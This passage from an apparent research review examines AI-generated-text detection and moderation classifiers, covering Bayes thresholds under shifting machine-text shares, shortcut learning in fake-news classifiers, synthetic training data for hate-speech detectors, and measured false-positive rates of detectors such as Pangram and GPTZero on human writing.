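This is the Bayes rule for the problem. Now let both curves have standard deviation 1, with the human mean at 0 and the machine mean at *d*. Taking logarithms and solving for *x* gives the threshold:

$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-m}{m}$$

When human and machine text have equal shares, the logarithm is zero and the threshold lies halfway between the two means. When most of the text is machine-generated, the logarithm is negative and the threshold moves into the human range.

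| Distance between means | Machine share | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall on machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2.10 | 1.8% | 46% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84% |
| 2 | 90% | −0.10 | 54% | 98% |
| 4 | 10% | 2.55 | 0.5% | 93% |
| 4 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.3% | 98% |
| 4 | 90% | 1.45 | 7.3% | 99.5% |

With a distance of two standard deviations, the detector ends up flagging more than half of all human writing. Per million posts, the number of human posts it wrongly flags rises from about 16,000 to 54,000, even though the total number of human posts falls from 900,000 to 100,000. Precision still rises, from 74% to 94%, so an operator who watched only precision would think the detector was improving.

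Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves how a probability should change when only the base rate changes. For a single post, the rule amounts to multiplying the odds that it is machine text by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. If the machine share rises from 10% to 90%, the base-rate odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. A post with a 50% probability of being machine text when the share is 10% is the same post with a 98.8% probability when the share is 90%.

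This change can happen without anyone deciding on it. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms optimize for accuracy, which in effect means a cut-off at a probability of 50%. If operators retrain a classifier on each week's posts, in whatever proportions they arrive, its threshold will tend to move. The threshold of a detector trained on fixed proportions, as *MELD* was, won't move unless someone corrects the detector's output for the base rate.

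### Giving wrong flags more weight

The rule so far treats a wrongly flagged person and a missed machine post as equally bad. Elkan's framework allows them to have different costs. One of his examples is a bank that reasonably refuses a large card payment although the payment is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost so much more than an annoyed customer. In a case of suspected AI writing, the costs may well run the other way. If one wrong flag is as bad as *c* misses, the threshold becomes:

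$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{c\,(1-m)}{m}$$

At a machine share of 90%, the weight makes a large difference:

| Weight of a wrong flag | False-positive rate, means 2 apart | Recall on machine text, means 2 apart | False-positive rate, means 4 apart | Recall on machine text, means 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 98% | 7.3% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 15% | 83% | 2.1% | 98% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 42% | 0.5% | 92% |

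With a weight of 10 on wrong flags, the detector flags a post only if the probability that it is machine text is above 10/11, or about 91%. A weight of 100 raises the threshold to about 99%, so the post that went from 50% to 98.8% would not be flagged. To keep the false-positive rate where it was at a machine share of 10%, an operator would have to multiply the weight by 81, which exactly cancels the change in the base rate. Few institutions are likely to express their values in such numbers, and a cap on the false-positive rate is a simpler way to get similar protection. When the two kinds of text are hard to tell apart, either method lets most machine text through.

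### When the assumptions fail

Operators need to know the machine share to set the Bayes threshold, and a filter that estimates it from unlabelled posts can go wrong. In *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) study a simple automatic correction that moves the threshold to the average score of incoming data. The correction works if everyone's scores have shifted far enough. But Jhawar and Wang prove that it moves the threshold the wrong way if only the class shares have changed.

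With mean scores of 0 for human text and 2 for machine text, for example, an average score of 1.8 could mean that the machine share is 90%, or that the shares are still equal and all scores have risen by 0.8. The threshold with the fewest errors is −0.10 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which case applies. If the machine share is 90%, wrongly setting the threshold at 1.8 would flag fewer human posts than the correct threshold, only 3.6%, but would miss 42% of the machine text.

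The overlap between human and machine writing limits how accurate any threshold can be. Schnell shows that when human and machine text are equally common, even an ideal detector has an average error of half the overlap between their distributions. In the illustration, the error is 15.9% when the means are two standard deviations apart and 2.3% when they are four apart. A better detector can use evidence that a cruder one misses, but it can't separate texts that either source might have produced.

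If the human and machine distributions overlap heavily, with means only one standard deviation apart, and 90% of posts are machine-generated, the rule that minimises total errors flags 95.5% of human posts. It makes errors on 9.9% of all posts, hardly better than the 10% from flagging everything without looking at the text. In this case, total error is a poor guide to whether a detector is worth using.

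Both detector illustrations also assume that human writing stays the same while its share shrinks, which could easily be false. People who write routine business prose may be the first to hand it over to a language model, and those who still write for themselves may be unusual in other ways. If the remaining human writing looks less like machine text than before, a detector with a fixed threshold will flag less of it, while the anomaly filter will flag more.

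### Learning when most of the data is untrusted

Charikar and colleagues found a way around the breakdown point, which seems to rule out learning about human writing from a collection that is mostly machine text. They assume that a fraction α of the data comes from the source of interest and that the rest could be anything, including data chosen by an adversary. Instead of a single answer, their algorithm returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. They call this list-decodable learning.

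The list can be short because each serious candidate must fit a group that makes up about a fraction α of the data, and only about 1/α such groups can exist without overlapping. If a tenth of the posts are human, a list of about ten is enough. Bad data can do only limited damage to the right candidate, because the algorithm can separate very different data into its own cluster, and data that closely resembles the real data moves the estimate very little.

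For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues prove that the error of the best candidate is at most proportional to:

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

Here σ is a limit on the spread of the real data in any direction. The bound is a little over three times as large when 10% of the data is real as when 50% is. If at least 51% is real, the list needs only one entry.

A small trusted sample is then enough to pick out the right candidate. The number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. In the first illustration, the list might contain one candidate near 0 and another near 4. A single post known to be human would lie closer to the correct candidate 97.7% of the time, and the average of three such posts would do so 99.97% of the time. The share of machine text does not affect this last step.

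Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) later improved the accuracy. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, they show that for data with a simple bell-curve shape, a longer list can contain a candidate as close to the true average as one likes. They also prove that with any method, the list must grow very quickly as the permitted error shrinks. But neither the list's length nor the number of trusted examples needed to choose from it depends on how many features describe each text.

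These theorems are far from a working filter. They mostly concern averages, and knowing the average of human writing is not enough to identify who wrote a particular post. For a standard kind of linear classifier, Charikar and colleagues concede that their general bound is "essentially vacuous". The theorems also require the real data to come from one reasonably compact source, but Schnell argues that human prose has no single distribution, because a novelist, a schoolchild and a scientist writing in a second language differ too much.

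The choice of trusted sample therefore matters more than its small size suggests. If an operator verified a few dozen essays in standard English, those essays would probably favour the candidate that describes them best. The resulting filter could recognise human writing in a mostly machine-generated stream but still flag the post that begins "But I ain't doing no dishes".

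## How do models trained mainly on machine text treat human writing?

A filter that learns only from machine text tends to treat human writing as abnormal, even when nothing is wrong with it. Classifiers that judge content, such as fake news detectors, are harder to predict. In the most thorough experiment so far, a classifier trained on data in which every human-written example was fake rejected most real news written by humans. A classifier trained on no human writing accepted most real news written by humans, but also accepted more than half of the human-written fakes.

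### Learning machine text alone

Zeng and colleagues built the main version of their detector, which treats machine text as normal, with a method called DeepSVDD. The system fixes the centre *c* of the machine-text embeddings at the start. Training then adjusts the encoder, a version of the language model RoBERTa that turns each text *x* into its embedding φ(*x*), to reduce the average squared distance between the machine texts and the centre:

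$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \phi(x_i) - c \rVert^2$$

All *N* texts in this sum are machine-generated, so training packs machine text around the centre and puts no direct pressure on human text.

The test data combined text from 27 language models with human writing from ten domains. One measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that a random human text lies further from the centre than a random machine text, so guessing would give 50%. Another, FPR95, is the false-positive rate at the threshold where recall is 95%. The full system had an AUROC of 98.3% and an FPR95 of 8.9%. But it also used the contrastive objective, which compares human and machine texts during training, so it had not learned from machine text alone. Zeng and colleagues tested the parts separately:

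| Training | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine text as the norm, plus contrastive objective | 98.3% | 8.9% |
| Machine text as the norm, nothing else | 93.7% | 33.7% |
| Contrastive objective alone | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Human text as the norm, nothing else | 69.6% | 79.1% |

The second row is the fairest test of a filter trained only on machine text, and the filter still ranks human writing as more abnormal than machine writing about 94% of the time. A filter trained only on human text works much worse. Human writing seems too varied to cluster around a single centre, which is a problem for anyone hoping to protect human writers with such a filter.

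A spam filter that used the full system's score and threshold, but treated distance from the centre as suspicious, would flag more than nine in ten human texts as too unusual. The exact rates depend on which class counts as "positive" in FPR95, which the paper doesn't make clear. If it is human text, the filter would flag 95% of human texts and 8.9% of machine texts. If it is machine text, the filter would flag 91.1% of human texts and 5% of machine texts. With machine text as the only training data, the filter would flag 95% of human texts and a third of machine texts in the first case, or 66% of human texts and 5% of machine texts in the second.

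A filter like this could also misclassify text from new language models. When the test included text from models absent from the training data, the full system's AUROC fell to 93.4% and its FPR95 rose to 25.8%. New subject areas made hardly any difference (97.9% and 10.2%). The likely reason is that the system expects human writing to lie further from the centre, and text from an unfamiliar model lies further out too. Performance also fell on a dataset of text altered to evade detection. Its machine texts were still close together, with an average distance of 0.19, but AUROC fell to 94.7% and FPR95 rose to 38.3%.

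### Why a partial sample of human writing misleads

An ordinary two-class detector does learn from human text, but only from whatever its builders collected. To prove their theorem that such a detector can do well in training but badly in use, Zeng and colleagues construct one whose largest errors fall on kinds of text that are rarer in the training data than in real life, so the errors cost little during training. The damage depends on *D* + 1, where *D* is the divergence between the two sets of human texts. If *u* is the share of each kind of human writing in use and *t* is its share in training, then:

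$$D + 1 = \sum_k \frac{u_k^2}{t_k}$$

Suppose 20% of human writing is of kinds that make up only 1% of the human training sample. Then *D* + 1 is 0.8²/0.99 + 0.2²/0.01, or about 4.6. If half of all texts are human, the theorem's bound implies that the detector's excess loss is at least twice as large in use as in training. If those kinds make up only 0.1% of the sample, the excess loss in use is at least 18 times that in training.

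The theorem assumes that the training data give the true probability that a text is machine-made. Zeng and colleagues concede that this assumption usually fails, and they prove a second result for that case. Suppose posts resembling "But I ain't doing no dishes" make up one in 100,000 of the human training examples and two in 100,000 of the machine ones, because a language model produced a few imitations. If the training set has equal numbers of human and machine texts, the data imply that such a post has a two-thirds chance of being machine text, even if people write nearly all such posts in real life. Even a perfectly trained detector would reproduce this mistake.

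The argument has some experimental support, since AUROC fell from 98.3% to 89.0% when Zeng and colleagues replaced the one-class method with an ordinary two-class one. Their comparisons with other teams' detectors are less reliable because the scores for some of those detectors differ between the paper's tables and its text.

### An experiment with real and fake news

Unlike Zeng and colleagues' detector, most filters on a platform judge whether content is acceptable, whoever wrote it. In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) tested how fake news classifiers perform as the share of machine text in their training data grows. They used four classes of article: human-written real news, human-written fake news, real news paraphrased by ChatGPT, and fake news written by ChatGPT. They trained ten small, older language models, such as BERT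 and RoBERTa, to label each article only as real or fake.

The experiment had three stages, which differed in the source of the *real* training examples. In "Human Legacy", people wrote all of them; in "Transitional Coexistence", people and ChatGPT each supplied half; and in "Machine Dominance", ChatGPT supplied all of them. Within each stage, Su and colleagues raised the machine-written share of the *fake* examples from 0% to 100%. Real and fake examples were always equal in number.

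These are the results for the larger version of RoBERTa, as the percentage of each class that it labelled correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Stage | Machine share of fake examples | Human real | Machine real | Human fake | Machine fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Legacy | 0% | 83.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| Human Legacy | 50% | 80.7 | 19.5 | 75.4 | 99.8 |
| Human Legacy | 100% | 97.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 99.8 |
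| Transitional Coexistence | 0% | 75.9 | 97.2 | 79.9 | 20.4 |
| Transitional Coexistence | 50% | 66.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 99.3 |
| Transitional Coexistence | 100% | 95.2 | 79.7 | 26.2 | 99.6 |
| Machine Dominance | 0% | 29.0 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 4.4 |
| Machine Dominance | 33% | 18.1 | 89.4 | 95.5 | 98.0 |
| Machine Dominance | 50% | 23.3 | 89.6 | 94.0 | 99.1 |
| Machine Dominance | 67% | 24.5 | 87.4 | 93.3 | 99.3 |
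| Machine Dominance | 100% | 85.4 | 85.7 | 43.7 | 99.5 |

Four of the five Machine Dominance rows look like the feared outcome, with the classifier calling 71% to 82% of genuine human news fake. But the machine share of the training data can't be the cause. Three of the training sets in the table are exactly half machine text, and they give very different results for real human news:

- 97.6% correct when people wrote the real examples and ChatGPT the fake ones
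- 66.6% when each wrote half of both
- 29.0% when ChatGPT wrote the real examples and people the fake ones

Training data with no human text at all gave 85.4%, slightly better than the 83.7% from training data that was entirely human.

### Origin as a shortcut

Su and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut the classifiers learned. A story's truth is hard to judge from its wording, while its origin is comparatively easy to recognise. If origin and label are correlated in the training data, a classifier can get good results by recognising origin alone. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which writing style distinguished hyperpartisan from mainstream articles fairly well but distinguished fake news from real news poorly.

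The shortcut explains most of the results in the table. In every row of Machine Dominance but the last, all the human-written training examples are fake, so human style perfectly predicts the fake label and accuracy on real human-written news suffers. In Human Legacy, machine style predicts the fake label once machine-written fakes enter the training data, because every machine-written example is then fake. Accuracy on real machine-written news falls from 79.9% to about 20%.

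The classifiers were least accurate on real news written by humans when a third of the fake news in their training data was machine-written. Average accuracy across the ten classifiers was 28% when humans wrote all the fakes, 22% when machines wrote a third of them, and 90% when machines wrote them all. Nine of the ten classifiers did worse with a third than with none, and accuracy rose sharply only when no human-written fakes remained. Su and colleagues describe accuracy on real human news as rising with the share of machine-written fakes, which fits the later increases in that share but not the first.

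That 90% is less reassuring when compared with the acceptance rate for human-written fakes. The larger RoBERTa, trained on machine text alone, accepted 85% of real human news and 56% of human fakes. The 29-point gap measures how well it separated real human articles from fake ones. After training on human text alone, the gap was 62 points. Across all ten classifiers, the gap ranged from 3 to 30 points after machine-only training and from 44 to 62 after human-only training.

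So a classifier that has never seen human writing loses much of its ability to judge it, but doesn't necessarily reject it. The reverse problem was much smaller. The RoBERTa trained only on human articles separated real from fake machine articles by 65 points, about as well as it did for human ones. Length may explain part of the difference. ChatGPT's fake articles tended to be especially short, so a classifier trained on machine text could learn to use length as a clue. That clue would help little with human articles, because the real and fake ones were similarly long.

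Su and colleagues also tested the classifiers on political news after training them on the first collection. The worst result again came from Machine Dominance with a third of the fakes machine-written, where the larger RoBERTa correctly classified only six of 194 genuine human articles. The origin of the training text can't explain all of these errors, because the version trained only on human text correctly classified just 61. The genuine political articles were about ten times as long as the human-written fakes, which may have contributed to the errors in every version.

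### Advice on training mixes

Su and colleagues recommend training only on human-written real and fake news when the test articles are similar to the training data, or when the amount of machine text the classifier will receive is unknown. If the training data must include machine text, they recommend a smaller share than the classifier will receive in use. Their reason is that classifiers already detect machine-written fake news more easily than human-written fake news. Eight of the ten classifiers did so even when trained without any machine text.

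For unfamiliar subjects, they recommend adding some machine-written examples of both real and fake news, because accuracy then drops less when the subject changes. However, accuracy on genuine human news started lower with the mixed training data, and it remained lower despite the smaller drop. On political news, all five of the larger classifiers recognised fewer genuine human articles after mixed training than after training on human writing alone. RoBERTa recognised 22% after mixed training, compared with 31% after human-only training. Mixed training did improve results on machine-written articles and, for four of the five classifiers, on human-written fakes, so a fact-checking organisation might reasonably choose it. A platform that mainly wants to avoid wrongly flagging people should be more reluctant.

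The small, simple experiment used one language model from 2023 to write the machine articles, one collection for training, and no articles written jointly by people and machines. It is good evidence that the shortcut exists, but its percentages are a poor guide to how a current moderation system would perform.

### Which way the shortcut would point

Whether a filter treats machine style as a good or bad sign depends on the kind of content it is meant to catch. Spam is easy to generate, so a spam filter might learn to associate machine style with spam. An abuse filter might instead learn to associate human style with abuse, because many commercial language models refuse to write it. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write monologues in which fictional characters gave their views on groups such as immigrants or Muslims. Claude 3 Haiku produced usable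 text for only 12% of the prompts, and about 4% of that text counted as hate speech. Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights anyone can download, complied with 99% of the prompts, and 19% of its output was hateful. If people mostly use restrictive models, machine posts may be more polite on average than human ones.

On a hypothetical platform, 1% of machine posts and 10% of human posts are abusive, and one phrase is ten times as common in abusive posts as in harmless ones, whoever writes them. By Bayes' rule, a machine post with the phrase has a 9% chance of being abusive, while a human post with it has a 53% chance. A classifier that flags anything above 50% would flag the phrase only when the style seems human. Using style this way would make the classifier more accurate overall, so ordinary training would reward it, but the classifier would wrongly flag harmless human posts that contain the phrase.

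Some developers unintentionally build training data in which a text's origin strongly correlates with its label. For *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained guardrails, which are filters that screen requests to an AI application, for two financial tools at JPMorgan Chase. They had plenty of harmless queries from real users but few harmful ones, so they generated synthetic queries for all the harmful examples and used real queries for all the harmless ones.

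The pairing caused problems even before training. The pipeline included a language model that told real queries from synthetic ones, so that the generator could learn to write more realistic fakes. When Lakara and colleagues let the pipeline revise this model's instructions, the model drifted towards judging whether queries were safe or harmful instead, so they had to freeze the instructions.

A guardrail that had learned only the shortcut of treating human writing as harmless would flag none of the test queries, since they all came from real users. On the test for prompt injection (attempts to override a chatbot's instructions), flagging nothing would give 80% accuracy. The trained guardrail reached 95%, so it must have learned a good deal about the attacks themselves. On the test for off-topic queries, flagging nothing would give 77%, and the guardrail scored 76%. It caught some off-topic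 queries but wrongly flagged about as many on-topic ones. This result could reflect either the shortcut or a harder task.

### Moderation classifiers trained on synthetic text

Few studies train a moderation classifier entirely on machine text and then test it on human posts. The most useful is PersonaHate, in which Zhang and colleagues used their generated monologues to build a training set of 67,452 texts, half of them hateful. Since all the texts were machine-written, origin could not help a classifier predict the label. The classifier DeBERTa-v3, trained only on this set, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 88.9% on a machine-written test and between 70.9% and 78.8% on three human-written ones.

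That gap may exist because machine-written hate speech is easier to recognise, rather than because of the training data. *HateBench* (2025) found that existing detectors generally did better on machine text than on human text, including detectors with no special training on machine text. Human samples were also more scattered. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's current moderation model had an F1 of 0.94 on text from GPT-3.5 but 0.52 on human posts. Its score on text from GPT-4 was only 0.66, so machine text is not always easy to recognise.

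A better comparison takes detectors that already knew hate speech and looks at how further training on machine text changed them. These are the changes in F1, in percentage points, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results:

| Detector | Change on the machine-written test | Average change on three human-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +0.7 |
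| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | −0.8 |

The four detectors in Zhang and colleagues' study all improved significantly on average, but mostly on machine text. Performance on human posts hardly changed overall, although Cardiff-RoBERTa lost 6.2 points on one set of tweets. General-purpose language models gained more. Llama 3.1 8B improved by about 7.7 points on human posts and 7.5 on machine text. So machine-written examples can teach a model to recognise human hate speech, but they seem to add little once a detector has learned from human examples.

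Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Safer AI Moderation* that leading moderation models averaged an F1 of 0.92 on a test written by GPT. On a collection of ten human-labelled datasets, OpenAI's model scored 0.77 and Meta's Llama Guard 0.74. They suggest that these models had overfitted to synthetic training data, but they didn't test this by training the same model on different data. The labels may also explain part of the gap. For example, a post about having eaten yellow snow as a child counts as unsafe in their collection, and both models passed it as safe.

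Studies that compare synthetic with human training data disagree. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) trained one BERT classifier on human comments and others on machine-written comments, then tested them on the same human comments. The results were comparable, and synthetic data often improved accuracy on the rarer classes. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) found synthetic data competitive with real data in some tasks. *ToxiGAN* (2026) found that adding synthetic toxic text to a small training set could work as well as adding real labelled text.

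Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, trained models to rewrite toxic sentences politely. Models trained on toxic text generated by language models scored up to 30% worse than those trained on human text. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this to the language models repeating a small set of insults, whereas people's insults are far more varied. Their task was rewriting rather than classification, but a moderation classifier trained on the same narrow vocabulary might well miss human abuse that uses other words.

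These studies measure overall performance, which is a poor guide to wrong flags. An F1 score can stay the same while a classifier misses less abuse and flags more harmless posts. None of the studies compares how often a machine-trained moderation classifier flags harmless posts by humans and by machines, the comparison that matters most for human writers. *UniGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail trained partly on synthetic conversations, warns that false positives may unfairly affect users whose language differs from the training data, but does not measure the effect.

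The closest thing to a controlled test comes from search. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) trained the same search model, Contriever, once on human-written passages and once on machine-written versions of them. On a scale where positive scores mean a preference for human text, the first model scored +96.4 and the second −49.7. Changing only the training text reversed the model's preference in this test, though ranking passages is a different task from moderation.

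## How often do AI-text detectors flag human writing?

The best commercial AI-text detectors wrongly flag well under 1% of human texts of at least a few hundred words written before ChatGPT. Error rates are higher for very short texts and for verdicts that a text is partly AI-written, and some free detectors are close to useless. Nobody knows the rate for people writing today, because researchers can rarely be sure that a recent text involved no AI.

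### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors flag text with low perplexity, but perplexity depends on the subject as well as the author. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a few sentences GPT-4 wrote about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Few texts put those words together, so the result had a higher perplexity than the average human text, and a simple perplexity test would have classified it as human.

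Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for the subject by using two similar language models. It measures how surprising one model finds the actual words, and divides this by how surprising that model finds the other's predictions at the same points in the text (the cross-perplexity):

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity})}{\log(\text{cross-perplexity})}$$

An unusual subject raises both numbers, so their ratio changes little. The capybara text scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labelled it as machine text. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero also relies on perplexity, along with "burstiness", or how much perplexity varies through a text.

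Classifiers such as Pangram learn from human texts and machine-written counterparts. The company had about 28 million human documents, according to the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, but accuracy stopped improving after about 40,000 examples each of human and machine writing because most examples were too easy to teach the classifier anything more. Repeatedly retraining the classifier on human texts it had mistaken for machine writing cut the false-positive rate on texts kept out of training from 2.29% to 0.02%.

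The error rate still depends on which kinds of writing the developers can train on. A version trained without any email wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails. After further training on most of those emails, it made no errors on a test set of 1,000 others.

### Six kinds of writing

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four language models. They added a free RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise text from GPT-2. For each detector and genre, they chose the threshold that maximised recall of machine text minus the false-positive rate. These are the shares of human passages that the detectors wrongly flagged:

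| Genre | Average length in words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.50% | 2.38% | 1.70% | 31% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.75% | 1.00% | 2.18% | 52% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0.00% | 0.50% | 0.00% | 65% |
| News | 460 | 0.08% | 1.00% | 0.26% | 78% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.13% | 69% |
| Novels | 967 | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.25% | 53% |

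The 78% figure is a poor guide to detectors in general. On news, the free classifier more often than not ranked human passages as more machine-like than machine passages, so no threshold could have worked well. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of all the human passages, whereas the GPT-2 detector that Chambers and Kelley ran on Reddit posts flagged fewer than 2%. Jabarian and Imas may have read the classifier's score for "human" as its score for "AI", which could explain these odd results, but their paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

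Jabarian and Imas fitted the commercial detectors' thresholds separately for each genre, using the test passages themselves, an advantage that ordinary users lack. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. But this made little difference overall. With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram flagged no human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%.

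A more serious concern is that the detectors may have been trained on some of the test passages. Jabarian and Imas took the passages from public collections, including Amazon and Yelp reviews and novels from Project Gutenberg. Pangram's developers used all three sources in their own benchmark, and had 15 million reviews and 7 million books available for training.

### The policy cap

Jabarian and Imas propose a "policy cap" for institutions that care most about avoiding wrong accusations. The cap is a maximum false-positive rate that the institution fixes before choosing a threshold. Suppose a university will accept at most five wrong flags per 1,000 human essays, a cap of 0.5%. It runs each detector on known human essays, sets the threshold as low as the cap allows, and then compares how much machine text the detectors miss. The cap makes the detectors comparable even though a score of 0.9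 from one company does not mean the same as a 0.9 from another.

These are the shares of machine text that each detector missed, with the range across the four language models:

| Detector | Missed with a 0.5% cap | Missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | More than 99% | More than 99% |

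Pangram was the only detector that caught nearly all the machine text while staying within a 0.5% cap on the share of human passages flagged. GPTZero worked well with a 1% cap but missed 100% of the machine text with the 0.5% cap. It gave nearly all passages extreme scores, and about 14 of the 1,992 human passages (0.7%) scored as high as the machine text, so it could meet the 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing.

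A cap on false positives may not hold for text unlike the sample used to set it, as Open Pangram's higher error rate on old web pages shows. The sample also has to be large enough. The strictest cap that Jabarian and Imas tried was 0.01%, which allows only 0.2 false positives in a sample of 1,992 passages. Under that cap, Pangram wrongly flagged one passage, a rate of 0.05%.

### Zero errors in 495 passages

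Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages by 99 established authors. The passages were about 500 words long and came in equal numbers from blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages, or roughly one in ten of the fiction passages tested.

A detector with a small but real error rate could also get through 495 passages without a mistake. If the false-positive rate is *p* and the passages are independent, the chance of no flags is (1 − *p*)<sup>495</sup>. The usual upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

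$$(1-p)^{495} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/495} \approx 0.6\%$$

A stricter convention, which uses 2.5% instead of 5%, gives a bound of 0.74%. Epoch AI warns that the passages are not fully independent, because each author contributed five. If a detector always treated an author's five passages alike, the test would have only 99 independent trials, and the bound would be about 3%.

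In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. It flagged one, which implies a false-positive rate between 0.0005% and 0.11% with 95% confidence. This is consistent with Visokay and colleagues' check, in which two of 20,100 old web pages were flagged. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller test in which neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts from a public benchmark.

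Pangram keeps its false-positive rate low but misses some machine-written text as a result. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite PNAS abstracts, and Pangram labelled between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites as fully human, depending on the model. Four free detectors, including Binoculars, missed more than two-thirds of each model's rewrites at a false-positive rate of 1%.

An institution might try to catch more machine-generated text by running several detectors and acting if any of them flags a document. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated this with 23 classifiers, each trained on one model's rewrites and with a false-positive rate of 1%. Together they caught nearly all the machine text, but they also flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts. The figure would have been 21% if the classifiers had erred independently.

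### Admissions essays

All the human texts in these tests were public, so detector companies could have trained on them. Admissions essays are a better test in this respect, because applicants submit them privately. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. Each included at least five essays, most of them 250 to 500 words long. Three of the six yearly intakes applied before ChatGPT could have had much effect, although the 2022 deadline fell one day after its release. For those three years, the detectors flagged the following shares:

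| Verdicts counted as flags | Essays | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

A "mixed" verdict means the detector judged a text to be partly human and partly AI. Counting these verdicts as false positives raised Pangram's false-positive rate more than tenfold. The highest rates for applicants all come from 2022. A few of those flags may be correct, since some AI writing tools existed before ChatGPT.

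The rates for applicants are higher because each person had several chances to be wrongly flagged. The same would apply to a student who submits 40 pieces of work during a degree. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give the student a 4% chance of at least one wrong flag, and a rate of 1.6% would give a 48% chance.

Small defects in a file may also affect a detector's verdict. Isley and colleagues removed leftover page headers, formatting marks and essay questions before their final analysis, and this changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. Because those essays came from all six years, many may have been machine-generated. Still, a school that uploads raw documents can't assume it will get the error rates in the table.

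The programme prohibited generative AI from 2023 but didn't screen essays with a detector. Applicants who used AI were still admitted less often than similar applicants who didn't. After adjusting for about 400 other application features, Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points for a typical AI user. When they also adjusted for essay quality, the estimate rose to 2.6 points per essay. AI use may not have caused the difference, because the applicants may have differed in ways that weren't recorded in the data.

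The admissions officers' own suspicions were often wrong when checked against GPTZero. In an experiment, five officers each judged up to 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were more likely to be AI, GPTZero had classified about a third as human. The officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for GPTZero's classification and the measured quality of the writing. A human applicant whose essay sounds like AI may therefore get a lower rating even if no detector is used.

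### Recent and lightly edited abstracts

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, report much higher flag rates. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and ran Pangram and GPTZero on each one before and after a language model had edited it:

| Abstracts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
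|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, as published | 0% | 0% |
| 2023–2025, as published | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2013–2015, after light AI editing | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| 2023–2025, after light AI editing | 80.1% | 48.5% |

Only the first row gives a false-positive rate. The recent abstracts may have been written with AI, and nobody asked the writers whether they used it. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 contain text from a language model, so most of the flags could be correct where detectors flagged 9% to 15% of abstracts.

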